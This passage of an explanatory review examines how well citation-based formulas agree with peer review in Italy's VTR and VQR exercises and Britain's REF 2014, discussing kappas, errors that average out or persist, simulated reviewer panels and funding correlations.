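Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2013), in *National peer-review research assessment exercises for the hard sciences*, called national peer-review exercises potentially "a complete waste of money". They drew up rankings from free information, including one that listed universities from north to south, and found the VTR no more accurate than these lists. But they defined accuracy as closeness to their own citation ranking, so the comparison can't show that citations measure quality better than reviewers do. It does suggest that the grades of a few selected works are a poor guide to a university's productivity, which the VTR had not tried to measure.

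### How the dual system worked

The next round, the VQR for 2004–2010, required three outputs from every university researcher. The VTR had cost about €3.55 million for about 17,300 outputs, or roughly €200 each. At that price, reviewing just the 99,005 journal articles in the sciences, engineering, medicine and economics would have cost about €20 million. ANVUR instead used a formula for most of them and reviewers for the rest, and called this a dual system of evaluation.

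Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), in *Do they agree?*, describe the procedure outside economics:

1. The panel compared an article's citations up to the end of 2011 with those of articles worldwide from the same field and year. It noted whether the article was in the top 20%, the next 20%, the next 10% or the bottom half.
2. It placed the journal in one of the same four bands according to its impact factor.
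3. It looked up the two bands in a four-by-four table. When they were the same or similar, the table usually gave a class. An article in the top 20% on both counts was Excellent and earned 1 point.
4. When the bands conflicted, the table gave no class and the panel sent the article to two reviewers. They received the citation count and the impact factor along with the article.
5. ANVUR averaged the points over a department or university, regardless of whether they came from the table or from reviewers.

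Each panel wrote its own tables, at least 48 across the fields, and this made the top class easier to reach in some fields than in others. An article had to be in a high band for both citations and journal impact factor, and the two overlap more in some fields. In 2014 ANVUR published scores adjusted for such differences within each broad research area.

In economics and statistics, an article received the class that the panel had assigned to its journal, but more than five citations a year could raise it by one class.

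ANVUR needed the two methods to agree on individual articles because of the last step of the procedure. Suppose two departments do equally good work, which the formula would score at 0.70 on average and reviewers at 0.60. If reviewers grade 10% of one department's articles and 40% of the other's, the departments score 0.69 and 0.66. The gap comes entirely from how often the articles' citations and journals conflicted.

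Britain would not have had this problem if it had switched a whole subject from panels to metrics, because every department in that subject would have been scored in the same way. Baccini and colleagues therefore accept that Traag and Waltman were right to compare whole universities in the British case, but argue that the Italian system needed a different test. ANVUR had treated the class assigned by a formula and the class assigned by a reviewer as interchangeable, so it had to show that they were.

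### The two experiments

ANVUR ran one experiment for each of the first two VQR rounds. It drew a random sample of about a tenth of the submitted articles in each field, classed them with the formula and had two reviewers grade each article. The two reviewers' opinions were combined into a single final grade, which ANVUR compared with the formula's class using weighted kappa.

For 2004–2010 the sample contained 9,199 of the 99,005 articles. The experiment took place during the assessment, and reviewers outside economics could not tell that an article was part of it. For 2011–2014 ANVUR sampled 7,667 of 77,159 articles. This second experiment took place after the assessment had ended, so reviewers knew that their grades were for an experiment, and some refused.

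ANVUR released the data for individual articles in April 2019. In February 2014, Baccini had asked for the data from the earlier experiment, and two years later had still received no answer. The figures below come from the analysis Baccini and colleagues did after the 2019 release, using ANVUR's weights, and cover eight fields and the full samples.

| Field | 2004–2010: formula and final peer grade | 2004–2010: two reviewers | 2011–2014: formula and final peer grade | 2011–2014: two reviewers |
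|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Earth sciences | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Biology | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Medicine | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Civil engineering | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Economics and statistics | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
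| All fields | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Kappas for 2004–2010 were also low in mathematics and computer science (0.32 between the formula and reviewers, 0.33 between reviewers) and in physics (0.25 and 0.23). They varied more across smaller specialties, from 0.09 in electronic engineering to 0.56 in economics proper.

The lower figures for 2011–2014 do not necessarily mean that agreement got worse. ANVUR had moved from four classes to five, which gave graders more ways to differ, and had also changed its weights.

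### What to call a kappa of 0.34

ANVUR described the 2004–2010 result as "more than adequate" agreement that "fully justifies" using both methods. The same phrase appeared in the conclusions of every field's report, whether the kappa was 0.17 or 0.54. In a 2015 journal article about the exercise, Ancaiani and colleagues pointed out that kappa was always statistically different from zero and took this as a sign of "fundamental agreement".

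Statistical significance is the wrong test here because it shows only that the formula and the reviewers agreed more often than they would by chance. With thousands of articles, even a very small kappa is significant. The margin of error for the whole sample was about 0.015 either way, so a kappa of 0.03 would probably have been significant.

Baccini and De Nicolao looked up five published guides to interpreting kappa. A value of 0.34 is "fair" in two, "poor" in one and "unacceptable" in two. The 0.54 in economics ranges from "poor" to "acceptable". Baccini and De Nicolao's reading is clearly closer to the statistical literature than ANVUR's, but a label means little when the same value can be fair or unacceptable depending on the guide. They also made a slip when they wrote that kappas of 0.32 and 0.38 meant that about a third of the evaluations agreed. Kappa leaves out agreement expected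 by chance, so the share of articles placed in the same class can be much higher. In economics and statistics, the formula and the final peer grade matched exactly on 311 of 590 articles, or 53%, compared with about 25% expected by chance alone.

The kappa of 0.27 between two reviewers is also poor or unacceptable by the guides used to label 0.34 that way. If a low kappa were enough to rule out combining a formula's grades with reviewers' grades, it would also rule out combining grades from different reviewers, which every peer-reviewed assessment does.

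Some of ANVUR's published numbers were also wrong. Its report gave kappas of 0.38 for all fields and 0.61 for economics and statistics, but Baccini and De Nicolao showed in a letter to the journal that ANVUR had used the wrong weights for economics. In their 2017 reply, Benedetto and colleagues attributed this to a "factual error in editing of the table". They corrected economics to 0.54 and confirmed 0.34 for the whole sample, the figure Ancaiani and colleagues had already given. They also lowered the agreement between reviewers in agricultural and veterinary sciences from 0.27 to 0.17. Baccini and De Nicolao answered with *Errors and secret data in the Italian research assessment exercise* (2017). The original report had overstated the agreement, though the corrections did not settle the dispute over what the kappas meant.

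### Articles without a class or a review

ANVUR calculated its kappas only for articles that the formula had assigned to a class. In the 2004–2010 experiment, this excluded 1,602 of the 9,199 articles, about one in six, because their citation and journal indicators conflicted. Neither the official report nor the article by Ancaiani and colleagues mentioned this exclusion.

Baccini and De Nicolao suspected that articles without a formula class, which the dual system left to reviewers, were also harder for people to judge. Later data supported this, with agreement between two reviewers at 0.28 on articles with a formula class and 0.19 on those without one.

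Baccini and colleagues tried three ways of counting articles without a formula class when measuring agreement between the formula and the experts. Dropping these articles, as ANVUR did, gives a kappa of 0.34. Keeping them in the estimate of chance agreement gives 0.36. The strictest method, which counts each one as a complete disagreement, gives 0.23. For 2011–2014, the three results are 0.26, 0.27 and 0.21.

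The choice matters because 0.34 is above the 0.27 between two reviewers and 0.23 is below it. Baccini and colleagues conclude that ANVUR was wrong to say that the formula agreed with peer review better than reviewers agreed with each other. But the strict version is harsh, because a formula that matched the final grade on every article it classed would still score well below 1, and the comparison between two reviewers carries no such penalty. The strict version would be reasonable for a country planning to use the formula on every article. Italy used the formula only where it gave a class, so ANVUR's choice was defensible for judging those grades, though it should have reported what it had left out.

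The 2011–2014 experiment also lacked reviews for 503 articles. These gaps were spread unevenly across fields, although ANVUR had stated that they were proportional. Medicine lost 231 of 1,524 articles, or 15%, and industrial and information engineering lost 12%, while chemistry lost just over 1%. Baccini and colleagues calculated that the probability of such uneven losses arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁶. Nobody knows why reviewers declined or failed to deliver. If they tended to avoid articles that were hard to judge, the remaining sample would inflate both kinds of agreement.

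### The exception of economics

In the 2004–2010 experiment, the kappa for economics and statistics stood out clearly from those of the other nine fields. Baccini and De Nicolao tested whether it could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the others and found that it could not. They attributed the difference to changes that the economics panel had made to the procedure. They directed their criticism largely at Bertocchi, Gambardella and colleagues, who had taken part in the economics assessment and reported "fair to good agreement" in *Bibliometric Evaluation vs. Informed Peer Review* (2015). Both sides published replies in 2016.

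Much of the argument was about what the reviewers knew. In other fields, a reviewer might have received an article because its citations and journal conflicted, so the reviewer could not easily tell whether it was part of the experiment or what class the formula had given it. The economics panel used its journal list to grade every article in a listed journal, and sent the list to the reviewers. Any reviewer who received an article from a listed journal could therefore work out that it was in the experiment and look up its class.

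Bertocchi and colleagues (2016), in *Comment to: Do They Agree?*, answered that the panel had also sent out for review 1,135 articles from journals not on the list, and that an article's citations could still change its class. Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), in *Reply to the comment of Bertocchi et al*, pointed out that reviewers could see which journals were on the list, so including unlisted articles concealed nothing from them. Baccini and De Nicolao's argument is stronger. Bertocchi and colleagues had also already conceded the more important point, that reviewers knew where an article had appeared and were influenced by it, so the two assessments "are not independent". They suggested that a future experiment might hide the journal and the authors, but noted that reviewers could often guess both.

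The two sides also disagreed about who had decided the final grades. The two economics reviewers chose the same class for 264 of the 590 articles. Baccini and De Nicolao argued that panel members, who had also drawn up the journal list, had effectively graded the other 326 themselves. Bertocchi and colleagues put the number at no more than 15. The panel members had to stay within the range of the two reviewers' grades and used the average by default, so they could choose any grade only when one reviewer chose the top class and the other the bottom.

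The figures of 326 and 15 are both misleading. 326 is too high, because panel members who must choose between Excellent and Good are not grading freely. But they still had a choice to make, since the average of Excellent (1) and Good (0.8) is 0.9, which is not a class. Such choices affect kappa and must have arisen in far more than 15 cases. Nobody has shown how often the panel members picked the class that matched their journal list.

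Baccini and De Nicolao also noted that panel members knew an article's formula class when they chose its reviewers, and could have picked people likely to agree with that class. Bertocchi and colleagues took this as an accusation of manipulation and said that coordinating 36 panel members and over 700 reviewers would have been impossible. Baccini and De Nicolao replied that they had no evidence of such behaviour and were criticising the design because it could not rule it out.

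In the 2011–2014 experiment, the economics panel followed the same procedure as the other panels, and its kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.31. Baccini and colleagues see this as support for their explanation. The fall was about twice as large as in biology or medicine, so the change from four classes to five is unlikely to account for all of it. But the evidence does not support every part of their explanation. Reviewers in all fields knew they were taking part in the later experiment, so this knowledge cannot by itself explain the earlier result. Agreement between the two economics reviewers also fell, from 0.39 to 0.31, which the panel members who settled the final grades could not have affected.

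Some of the agreement in economics may reflect how economists judge research. HEFCE found a correlation of 0.75 between the British economics panel's grades and journal rank, which supports this explanation. Baccini and De Nicolao dismissed it because economists have argued bitterly about research evaluation, but economists can disagree about whether journals should count and still broadly agree on which ones are best. Even in 2011–2014, economics and statistics had the highest agreement between reviewers of any field.

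### A combined grade is an easier target

Ancaiani and colleagues wrote that combining a formula with peer review could be more reliable than combining two reviewers, because the formula agreed better with peer review than the reviewers agreed with each other. On the 2004–2010 articles that had a formula class, agreement was 0.34 between the formula and peer review and 0.28 between the reviewers, and the formula's figure was higher in seven of the ten fields. For 2011–2014 the figures were 0.26 and 0.24. ANVUR's report said that the formula's figure was "always higher", but in its own numbers the reviewers' figure was very slightly higher in psychology and in economics and statistics.

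The comparison also favours the formula. ANVUR compared the formula with the final grade, which combined two reviewers' opinions, but compared each reviewer with only one other reviewer. A combined grade is easier to match because the two reviewers' errors partly cancel. A third reviewer would also have agreed more with the combined grade than with either of the first two reviewers.

Correlations give a rough idea of the size of this advantage. If two reviewers' scores vary equally and correlate at r, anything that correlates equally with each of them has a higher correlation with their average:

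correlation with the average = correlation with one reviewer × √(2 / (1 + r))

With r at 0.28, the factor is 1.25. Dividing the formula's 0.34 by 1.25 gives 0.27, almost the same as the agreement between two reviewers. The same calculation for 2011–2014 reduces the formula's 0.26 to about 0.21, slightly below the reviewers' 0.24. These figures are approximate, because kappa is not a correlation and the panels did not always take a simple average, but they are enough to remove the formula's apparent lead. Traag and colleagues later avoided the problem by using a single reviewer as the reference.

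The formula therefore agreed with an individual reviewer about as well as another reviewer did, but both agreements were weak. Baccini and colleagues reach much the same view at the end of their paper, describing the two kinds of uncertainty as of the same order of magnitude. They still conclude from the weak agreement that metrics should not replace peer review for individual articles. The kappas alone do not justify this conclusion, because by the same standard one reviewer should not replace another.

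Even this result is uncertain, because the reviewers could see the journal's name and the citation count. This information could have drawn their grades towards the formula's, but also towards each other's, since both reviewers saw it. The VTR offers a partial check. Franceschet and Costantini point out that its reviewers could see impact factors, but that most of the citations came later and so could hardly have swayed them. The grades still correlated with later citations, which suggests that the agreement did not arise only from reviewers seeing citation counts. The journal's name could still explain some of the correlation, because it may have influenced the grades, and articles in prominent journals also tend to attract more citations.

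### Whether the differences cancel out

A department's average score can be accurate even when kappa is low. If the formula scores some articles too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel over a big department, as they do between reviewers. The dual system has a problem when one method gives consistently higher scores than the other, which kappa is not designed to detect. Two methods could have a kappa near zero and the same average, or a fairly high kappa and a consistent gap between their scores.

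Bertocchi and colleagues tested whether the formula and the reviewers gave different average scores in economics and statistics, and complained with some justice that Baccini and De Nicolao had ignored the result. The formula's average was only 0.019 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although it was about 0.05 higher in economics proper and in management. The formula rated 198 of the 590 articles Excellent and the reviewers 116, but the reviewers rated more articles Good or Acceptable, which made up most of the difference in average score. The choice of method would therefore have mattered little in a scheme that paid by average score, but it would have mattered in one that paid mainly for top grades, as Britain's does.

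ANVUR's reports show that reviewers gave lower scores overall than the formula did. The share of articles without a formula class ranged across fields from 0.9% to 26.5% in 2004–2010 and from 0.1% to 19.2% in 2011–2014. Baccini and colleagues found that fields with more peer-reviewed work generally had lower average scores. Bertocchi and colleagues stressed that ANVUR's rules did not allow comparisons between fields, but the agency itself published each field's average score in a press release, which newspapers used extensively. The same distortion could affect comparisons between two departments in one field if reviewers graded a larger share of one department's work.

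The lower scores may also have been deserved. Reviewers graded the books, book chapters and articles in journals outside the databases, and this work may have been weaker on average. Baccini and De Nicolao acknowledge that the published results cannot separate the two explanations, so a department with a low score might have done worse research or had more of its research graded by reviewers.

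## 2019 and 2020: agreement on institutions rather than articles

A formula can misgrade many of a department's articles and still get its average about right. Traag and Waltman tested this in their 2019 reanalysis of REF 2014. They accept that the weak article-level agreement in *The Metric Tide* is a reason not to use metrics to judge individual papers. But since the REF exists to assess and fund universities, they argue that the useful comparison is between the results a formula and a panel would produce for whole universities.

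Universities' results are used mainly for league tables and funding. League tables compare shares of highly graded work, which do not depend on how much a university submits. Funding depends on the number of four- and three-star outputs, so a university with the same shares as another but twice as many outputs gets about twice the money. Traag and Waltman checked agreement on both shares and totals.

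### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose a citation formula's scores for individual articles are typically off by 0.8 stars, up or down, and the errors are random and independent. The typical error in the average score of N articles is then 0.8/√N, which is 0.08 stars for 100 articles.

If the formula also marks every article in the department 0.2 stars too low, perhaps because researchers in its specialty cite little, averaging will not reduce this shared error, however many articles there are.

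| Articles averaged | Random error | Shared error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Most of the error in a single article's score is random, but random error averages out across a large department, leaving mostly the error its articles share. An article-level kappa or correlation mostly reflects random error, so we can infer little from it about the error in a large department's average. The same applies to panels. The effect of one reader's bad mood averages out over 100 outputs, but the effect of a whole panel's low opinion of a specialty does not.

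The average submission to REF 2014 had 432 outputs in clinical medicine, 157 in physics and 52 in music, drama and dance. With the figures above, the random error for submissions of these sizes would be 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11 stars, respectively.

### Why totals agree so well

Some of the highest correlations in this literature are between totals. In 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing compared universities' total citations with their average REF grade multiplied by staff numbers and found a correlation of 0.97. Traag and Waltman show that differences in university size alone can produce much of such a correlation.

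Let x be a university's citation score and y its panel score, and suppose the two are completely independent. Multiply both by the university's size, n, to get totals. If x and y have the same distribution, and neither depends on n, the correlation between the totals is

m²(E[n²] − E[n]²) / (E[x²]E[n²] − m²E[n]²)

where E stands for an average over universities and m is the mean of x and of y. In Traag and Waltman's example the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so m is 0.5 and E[x²] is 1/3. The sizes follow a lognormal distribution, with many small universities and a few very large ones, for which E[n]² is 2.72 and E[n²] is 7.39. The formula gives 1.17/1.78, or about 0.65, for two scores that have nothing to do with each other.

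Traag and Waltman report that the correlation in their example, with 1,000 simulated universities, may reach 0.7 to 0.8. A sample correlation can exceed the theoretical value when one university is far larger than the rest on both totals, because the fitted line then passes close to it. They also say that the correlation approaches 1 as sizes become more unequal. This is true of samples dominated by one very large university, but the theoretical value levels off at m²/E[x²], which is 0.75 here.

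Real scores probably vary less between universities than these invented ones, which makes the effect stronger. If the standard deviation of the scores is 30% of their mean, the same distribution of sizes gives a correlation of 0.88.

Across mathematics departments in REF 2014, the number of top-10% articles correlated with the number of four-star outputs at 0.96, but the share of top-10% articles correlated with the share of four-star outputs at only 0.39. Funding does depend on size, but most of the 0.96 correlation could come from the number of outputs each university submitted, which the funding bodies already know.

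### Differences in points and in money

Traag and Waltman wanted to measure how much a university's result might change. They first had to convert top-10% articles into four-star outputs. In physics, the panel awarded 1,363 four-star grades and Traag and Waltman counted 2,769 top-10% articles, which gives 0.49 four-star outputs per top-10% article. If 40% of a department's articles are in the top 10%, its predicted share of four-star work is 19.7%. If the panel gave four stars to 22%, the difference is 2.3 percentage points, or 10.5% of the panel's figure.

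The median absolute difference is the middle value of the first of these numbers across all universities in a field, and the median absolute percentage difference is the middle value of the second:

MAD = median of |predicted share − panel's share|

MAPD = median of (|predicted share − panel's share| / panel's share)

The percentage version is the same for shares and totals because the number of outputs cancels, so it roughly indicates how much of its output funding a typical university would gain or lose. Half of the universities would see a larger change than the median.

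The table gives results for eleven of the 36 subjects.

| Subject | In Web of Science | Correlation, totals | Correlation, shares | MAD (points) | MAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 95% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Clinical medicine | 95% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Public health | 90% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 16% |
| Chemistry | 99% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 23% |
| Sociology | 57% | 0.86 | 0.27 | 4.8 | 26% |
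| Economics | 78% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 27% |
| Biological sciences | 97% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 9.0 | 32% |
| Mathematics | 85% | 0.96 | 0.39 | 5.9 | 33% |
| Computer science | 61% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 7.3 | 46% |
| Law | 18% | 0.87 | 0.40 | 8.1 | 85% |
| Music, drama and dance | 15% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 17.8 | 98% |

In physics, switching to the formula would change a typical university's four-star share by about 3 percentage points. An average physics submission had about 33 four-star outputs, each worth roughly £10,000 a year, so a 12% change in that number comes to about £40,000 a year.

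Economics has the highest correlation of any subject, but its median percentage difference is more than twice that of physics. Sociology has one of the lowest correlations and a slightly smaller median difference than economics. Correlation depends on how large the formula's errors are relative to the spread between departments. If the panel gave most sociology departments similar results, a formula could rank them poorly and still come close to the panel's result for each one. A small median difference therefore does not prove that the formula measures quality well, since giving every department the field's average would also produce small differences where departments are alike.

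Metrics agreed least with peer review in the arts and humanities, where the median percentage difference ranged from 52% in philosophy to 99% in art and design. Most work in these subjects was missing from the database. But missing data cannot explain the weak agreement in civil engineering, where the database covered 90% of outputs and the correlation between shares was only 0.28.

### Selected outputs or everything

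Elsevier had also compared REF 2014 results with citations for whole departments, and found much weaker agreement, about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine and 0.5 in public health. Traag and Waltman think the main reason is probably that Elsevier counted everything a university had published, while they counted only what it had submitted. Elsevier also used a different database and broader fields. If Traag and Waltman are right, much of the agreement in their own study depends on universities having selected their best work, and that selection is the expensive part of the exercise.

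Pride and Knoth (2018), in *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis*, recommended metrics partly to save that money. They found citation counts for 145,415 of the submitted outputs in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large free database, and compared each department's median count with its average grade. The correlation reached 0.80 in chemistry and in biology, without adjustment for field or year. Using the mean instead of the median lowered the biology correlation to 0.19, presumably because a few very highly cited papers distort the mean.

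Rankings were less precise than these correlations suggest. In the ten most cited subjects, which averaged 45 departments each, ranking departments by their median citations at the time of the REF put them an average of seven places too high or too low. In mechanical engineering the method got the top two right but put Brighton 13 places too high.

Pride and Knoth also doubted that panel members could read the outputs properly. The 20 members of the physics panel had about ten months to grade 6,446 outputs. Each output had two readers, so each member had to read 644 on average. Pride and Knoth concluded that using citations alone could have saved a significant part of the £246 million that REF 2014 cost, at least in highly cited subjects. Their data do not support savings on that scale, because their method still relied on outputs that universities had selected, and preparing submissions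 accounted for £212 million of the total.

The eleven most cited subjects in their data were the same eleven whose panels received citation counts, so some of the agreement may come from panels having used the counts. Traag and Waltman reply that if reviewers mostly repeat the metrics, it's hard to see what the reviewing adds.

Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2019), in *Like-for-like bibliometric substitutes for peer review*, looked for an indicator that would make submissions unnecessary. They counted everything universities published in chemistry, physics, and economics and business. For each university, they estimated how quickly the number of its papers falls towards the top of the world citation ranking. A university at the world average has 10% of its papers in the top 10% and 1% in the top 1%. A much stronger university might have 20% in the top 10% and, on their model, 4% in the top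 1%.

Rodríguez Navarro and Brito argued that a true substitute for the panel must match its numbers as well as its ranking. For each subject, they therefore chose the percentile at which the ratio between the indicator and the four-star share averaged 1.0. Because this choice fixes the average, only the spread around it tests the indicator. Some universities deviated clearly from 1.0. They concluded that substitution was possible in many areas but would need more research.

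The REF's submission limit may have caused one deviation. The REF accepted at most four outputs per person, so a researcher with six four-star papers could get credit for only four of them. The strongest universities probably lost the most credit under this limit. An indicator that counts all outputs might correctly rank them higher than the panel did.

### A simulated second panel

Whether a 12% change is large depends on how much the results would change if a second panel graded the same work. Traag and Waltman had no data on this, so they simulated it:

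1. Every output has a true value. Values within a department follow a lognormal distribution, which they adjusted to reproduce the department's actual share of four-star work.
2. The panel perceives this value multiplied by a random error that averages 1. It awards four stars if the result passes a threshold.
3. The computer draws true values that fit the grades the panel actually gave, adds new errors and grades everything again, 1,000 times.

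The answer depends heavily on the size of the error, which Traag and Waltman assumed. They tried a small error with a variance of 0.1 and a large one with a variance of 1, on a logarithmic scale where the true values within a department also have a variance of 1. Two panels' perceived values for a department's outputs would correlate at 0.91 on that scale with the small error and at 0.50 with the large one. If 22% of the outputs get four stars, the panels' agreement on which outputs deserve them would have a kappa of roughly 0.7 with the small error and 0.3 with the large one. Weighted kappa between Italian reviewers was about 0.25, so the large error is believable for people working alone, though perhaps not for panels that discuss their scores.

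In many fields, the simulated second panel changed a typical university's number of four-star outputs by 10 to 15%. If this is realistic, chance decides a noticeable part of a department's funding even when no metrics are used. In physics, the formula and the panel differed by about as much. Traag and Waltman also name clinical medicine and public health as fields where metrics come close to the internal agreement of peer review, but in both, the percentage difference between formula and panel was larger than in the simulation.

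The formula would have given both Oxford and Queen Mary 22% fewer four-star outputs in physics than the panel did. In the simulation with the small error, a second panel would have changed Oxford's count by between −14% and +9%, so reviewer error of that size would not explain its loss. Queen Mary's range was −33% to +28%, so reviewer error could easily explain the same loss.

The model treats errors on different outputs as unrelated. A real second panel might have more specialists in one area and fewer in another, so its differences from the first might not average out across outputs. The simulation leaves this out and probably understates how much two panels could differ. Traag and Waltman recommended measuring reviewer uncertainty in the next REF instead of assuming it, and stressed that they were not proposing to replace peer review. They had examined only the argument against metrics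 based on low agreement with peer review, and found that it did not hold for at least some fields.

### A real second reviewer

Traag and colleagues used Italian data to replace the simulation with real reviewers. The data covered 4,560 articles from 78 universities. ANVUR had sampled these articles for its experiment on the 2011–2014 round. The researchers compared the first reviewer's marks, which run from 3 to 30, with both the second reviewer's marks and the citation scores. Two of the three researchers, Malgarini and Sarlo, worked for ANVUR.

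For single articles, the median difference from the first reviewer's score was about 3 points, whether the comparison was with citations, the journal's citation rate or the second reviewer's score. The difference was generally smaller for universities' averages, as expected if errors cancel out. In most fields, citations predicted the first reviewers' average score for a university about as well as the second reviewers' scores did. Journal indicators did about as well as citations.

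Physics was the clearest exception. The median difference between universities' averages was 1.9 points (7.9% of the score) for citations and 1.0 point (3.7%) for the second reviewers. In the British comparison, which used a simulated panel as the benchmark, metrics had performed best in physics. In agricultural and veterinary sciences, the median difference in points was also smaller for the second reviewers (0.9) than for citations (1.3), although the published percentages show a smaller difference for citations.

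In physics, citations and second reviewers were off by similar amounts on single articles, but averaging across articles reduced the reviewers' error more. This would happen if reviewers' errors were mostly random while citations consistently undervalued some departments' specialties, because averaging does not remove an error that a department's articles share. However, this is only one field, and the samples were small enough that chance may have contributed.

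Small samples limit the whole test. The data contain about 58 articles per university across about ten fields, so many averages cover only a handful of articles, and random error makes up much of the difference. A full assessment would have about twelve times as many articles, which would cut random errors to less than a third. If citations have more shared error than reviewers do, citations would then do worse than reviewers in fields where this sample shows a tie. Traag and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis for universities with at least five articles in a field, but five is still very few.

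They also point out that real assessments use more than one reviewer per article. Two pairs of reviewers would probably agree more closely than two individual reviewers, which would raise the standard that citations have to meet.

### The correlation of 0.9997

Checchi, Ciolfi and colleagues (2019) used the Italian formula to grade the articles submitted to REF 2014, then calculated how much money each university would have received. The correlation with actual funding was 0.9997. Their study, *Have You Read This?*, is a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics. ANVUR supported the project, and three of the five researchers worked there.

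The formula came from the 2011–2014 round. It gives each article two percentiles, one for its citations and one for its journal, and plots them as a point in a square. Four parallel sloping lines divide the square so that the best 10% of the world's articles fall in the top class, the next 20% in the second, and so on. The slope of the lines sets how much the journal counts, which is more for newer articles. Checchi and colleagues could grade 139,468 of the 190,962 outputs, or 73%. They also graded articles whose citation and journal percentiles conflicted, which ANVUR would have sent to reviewers.

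They calculated funding using the English funders' rule, which counts a four-star output as four three-star ones. The rule then multiplies the result by the number of staff and by a weight of 1, 1.3 or 1.6, depending on the cost of the subject.

The correlation of 0.9997 is so high partly because outputs made up 65% of the assessment, and Checchi and colleagues left the panels' scores for the rest, research environment and impact, unchanged. The journal version, *Have you Read This?* (Checchi, Ciolfi and colleagues, 2021), also reports a correlation of 0.9939 for funding based on outputs alone.

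Most of the remaining agreement could come from size. The same study reports correlations for departments' average grades, which do not depend on size. These correlations average 0.81 in the 18 subjects where the formula could grade at least three quarters of the outputs, and 0.63 across all 36 subjects.

| Subject | Outputs the formula could grade | Correlation, average grade | Correlation, funding |
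|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 98% | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Chemistry | 98% | 0.86 | 0.995 |
| Mathematics | 91% | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| Sport sciences | 84% | 0.52 | 0.985 |
| Music, drama and dance | 17% | 0.14 | 0.913 |
| Modern languages | 28% | 0.001 | 0.964 |

In modern languages, the formula's average grades had no relation to the panel's, but the correlation in funding was 0.964. Checchi and colleagues suggest that funding correlations are high in the humanities because departments that publish in the best journals also produce the best books. If that were the reason, the average grades would have been correlated too. Staff numbers are a better explanation, because both the formula's and the panel's funding figures depend on them.

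Checchi and colleagues do not report the correlation that would result from giving every department in a subject the same grade and allocating funding by staff numbers. Without that benchmark, it is impossible to tell how much the formula's assessment of research quality contributed to the correlation of 0.9939.

The study makes the fair point that funding goes to whole universities, so if the formula gives too much credit to a university's chemists and too little to its historians, the errors partly cancel in the total. But the near-perfect correlation does not support the study's conclusion that funding would have changed very little. Large universities dominate the correlation, so a small one could lose half its money with little effect on it. The biggest discrepancies were at institutions with very little funding, often art or music schools. Traag and Waltman's data for biology show a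 correlation of 0.98 between totals despite a typical difference of 32%.

### When the errors run the same way

Baccini and colleagues accept that errors may cancel out in averages, but only if they are random or affect different units equally. Italy's mix of bibliometric formula and peer review might not meet this condition. In *Bibliometrics or Peer Review for Research Assessment*, a general-audience summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they warn that such a mix may give much worse information than either method alone. This objection does not apply to a subject assessed entirely by metrics.

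A second kind of shared error can arise even when one formula grades everyone. Suppose half the articles in a field deserve four stars and half deserve three, and the formula grades 70% of each kind correctly. Its mistakes are random and equally likely in every department. If 90% of a department's articles deserve four stars, the formula will give four stars to only 66% of its articles (70% of those that deserve them plus 30% of the rest). If 10% deserve four stars, the formula will give them to 34%. Assessing more articles would not correct either figure. An excellent department has more articles that the formula can underrate than overrate, so most of the errors lower its score.

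The formula would still rank every department correctly, apart from chance errors, and the correlation with the true shares would be close to 1. But the gap between the two departments would shrink from 80 percentage points to 32, and in a system that pays for four-star work, the better department would lose more than a quarter of its funding for that work.

Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, found this pattern in provisional grades from REF 2021. They ranked 73,612 articles published from 2014 to 2017 by field-normalised citations within each subject, then assigned the same number of each grade as the panel had. Departments with high grades from the panel did worse under this scheme in every subject except chemistry. When they ranked articles by their journals' citation rates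 instead, high-scoring departments did worse in all 34 subjects.

The result fits the argument, but it does not show how large the shared error is. Thelwall and colleagues assumed that the panel's grades were correct. If luck affected the grades, some departments came top partly by luck and would lose ground under a second panel too. Ties may also have contributed, because many articles had the same citation score and Thelwall and colleagues broke these ties at random, which pulls departments towards the middle.

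A funder could also partly correct this kind of error. If it knew that the formula compresses the differences between departments' scores, it could expand them again, provided the amount of compression was stable between rounds. Traag and Waltman's exchange rate would not do this, because it multiplies every department's share by the same number. No rescaling would help a department whose specialty attracts few citations.

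Thelwall and colleagues also checked whether the errors depended on the author or the kind of research. Work with a woman as first author did slightly better under citations than under the panels in 26 of the 34 subjects, though the difference was rarely clear in any single subject. Interdisciplinary work did noticeably better under citations in economics and law, but not overall. Errors this small and uneven would probably change few departments' results.

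Small departments publish too few articles for even random errors to cancel out. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito needed roughly 80 to 120 papers a year for an accurate estimate, and many university departments publish fewer. Checchi and colleagues found closer agreement for larger units and advised against using the formula for very small groups, let alone individuals.

The formula would have given Aberystwyth 255% more four-star outputs in physics than the panel did. But in Traag and Waltman's simulation, a second panel could also have changed Aberystwyth's number by about 100% in either direction, even with the small error assumed for peer review.

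## 2010 to 2026: citation gaming and the decision to keep expert panels

Most of the comparisons so far used citations from a time when little depended on citation counts. Britain funded universities according to panel grades, and Italy announced its first formula in 2011, after researchers had published all the articles it would grade. Once citations bring money or promotion, researchers have a reason to collect them in ways that don't improve their work. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

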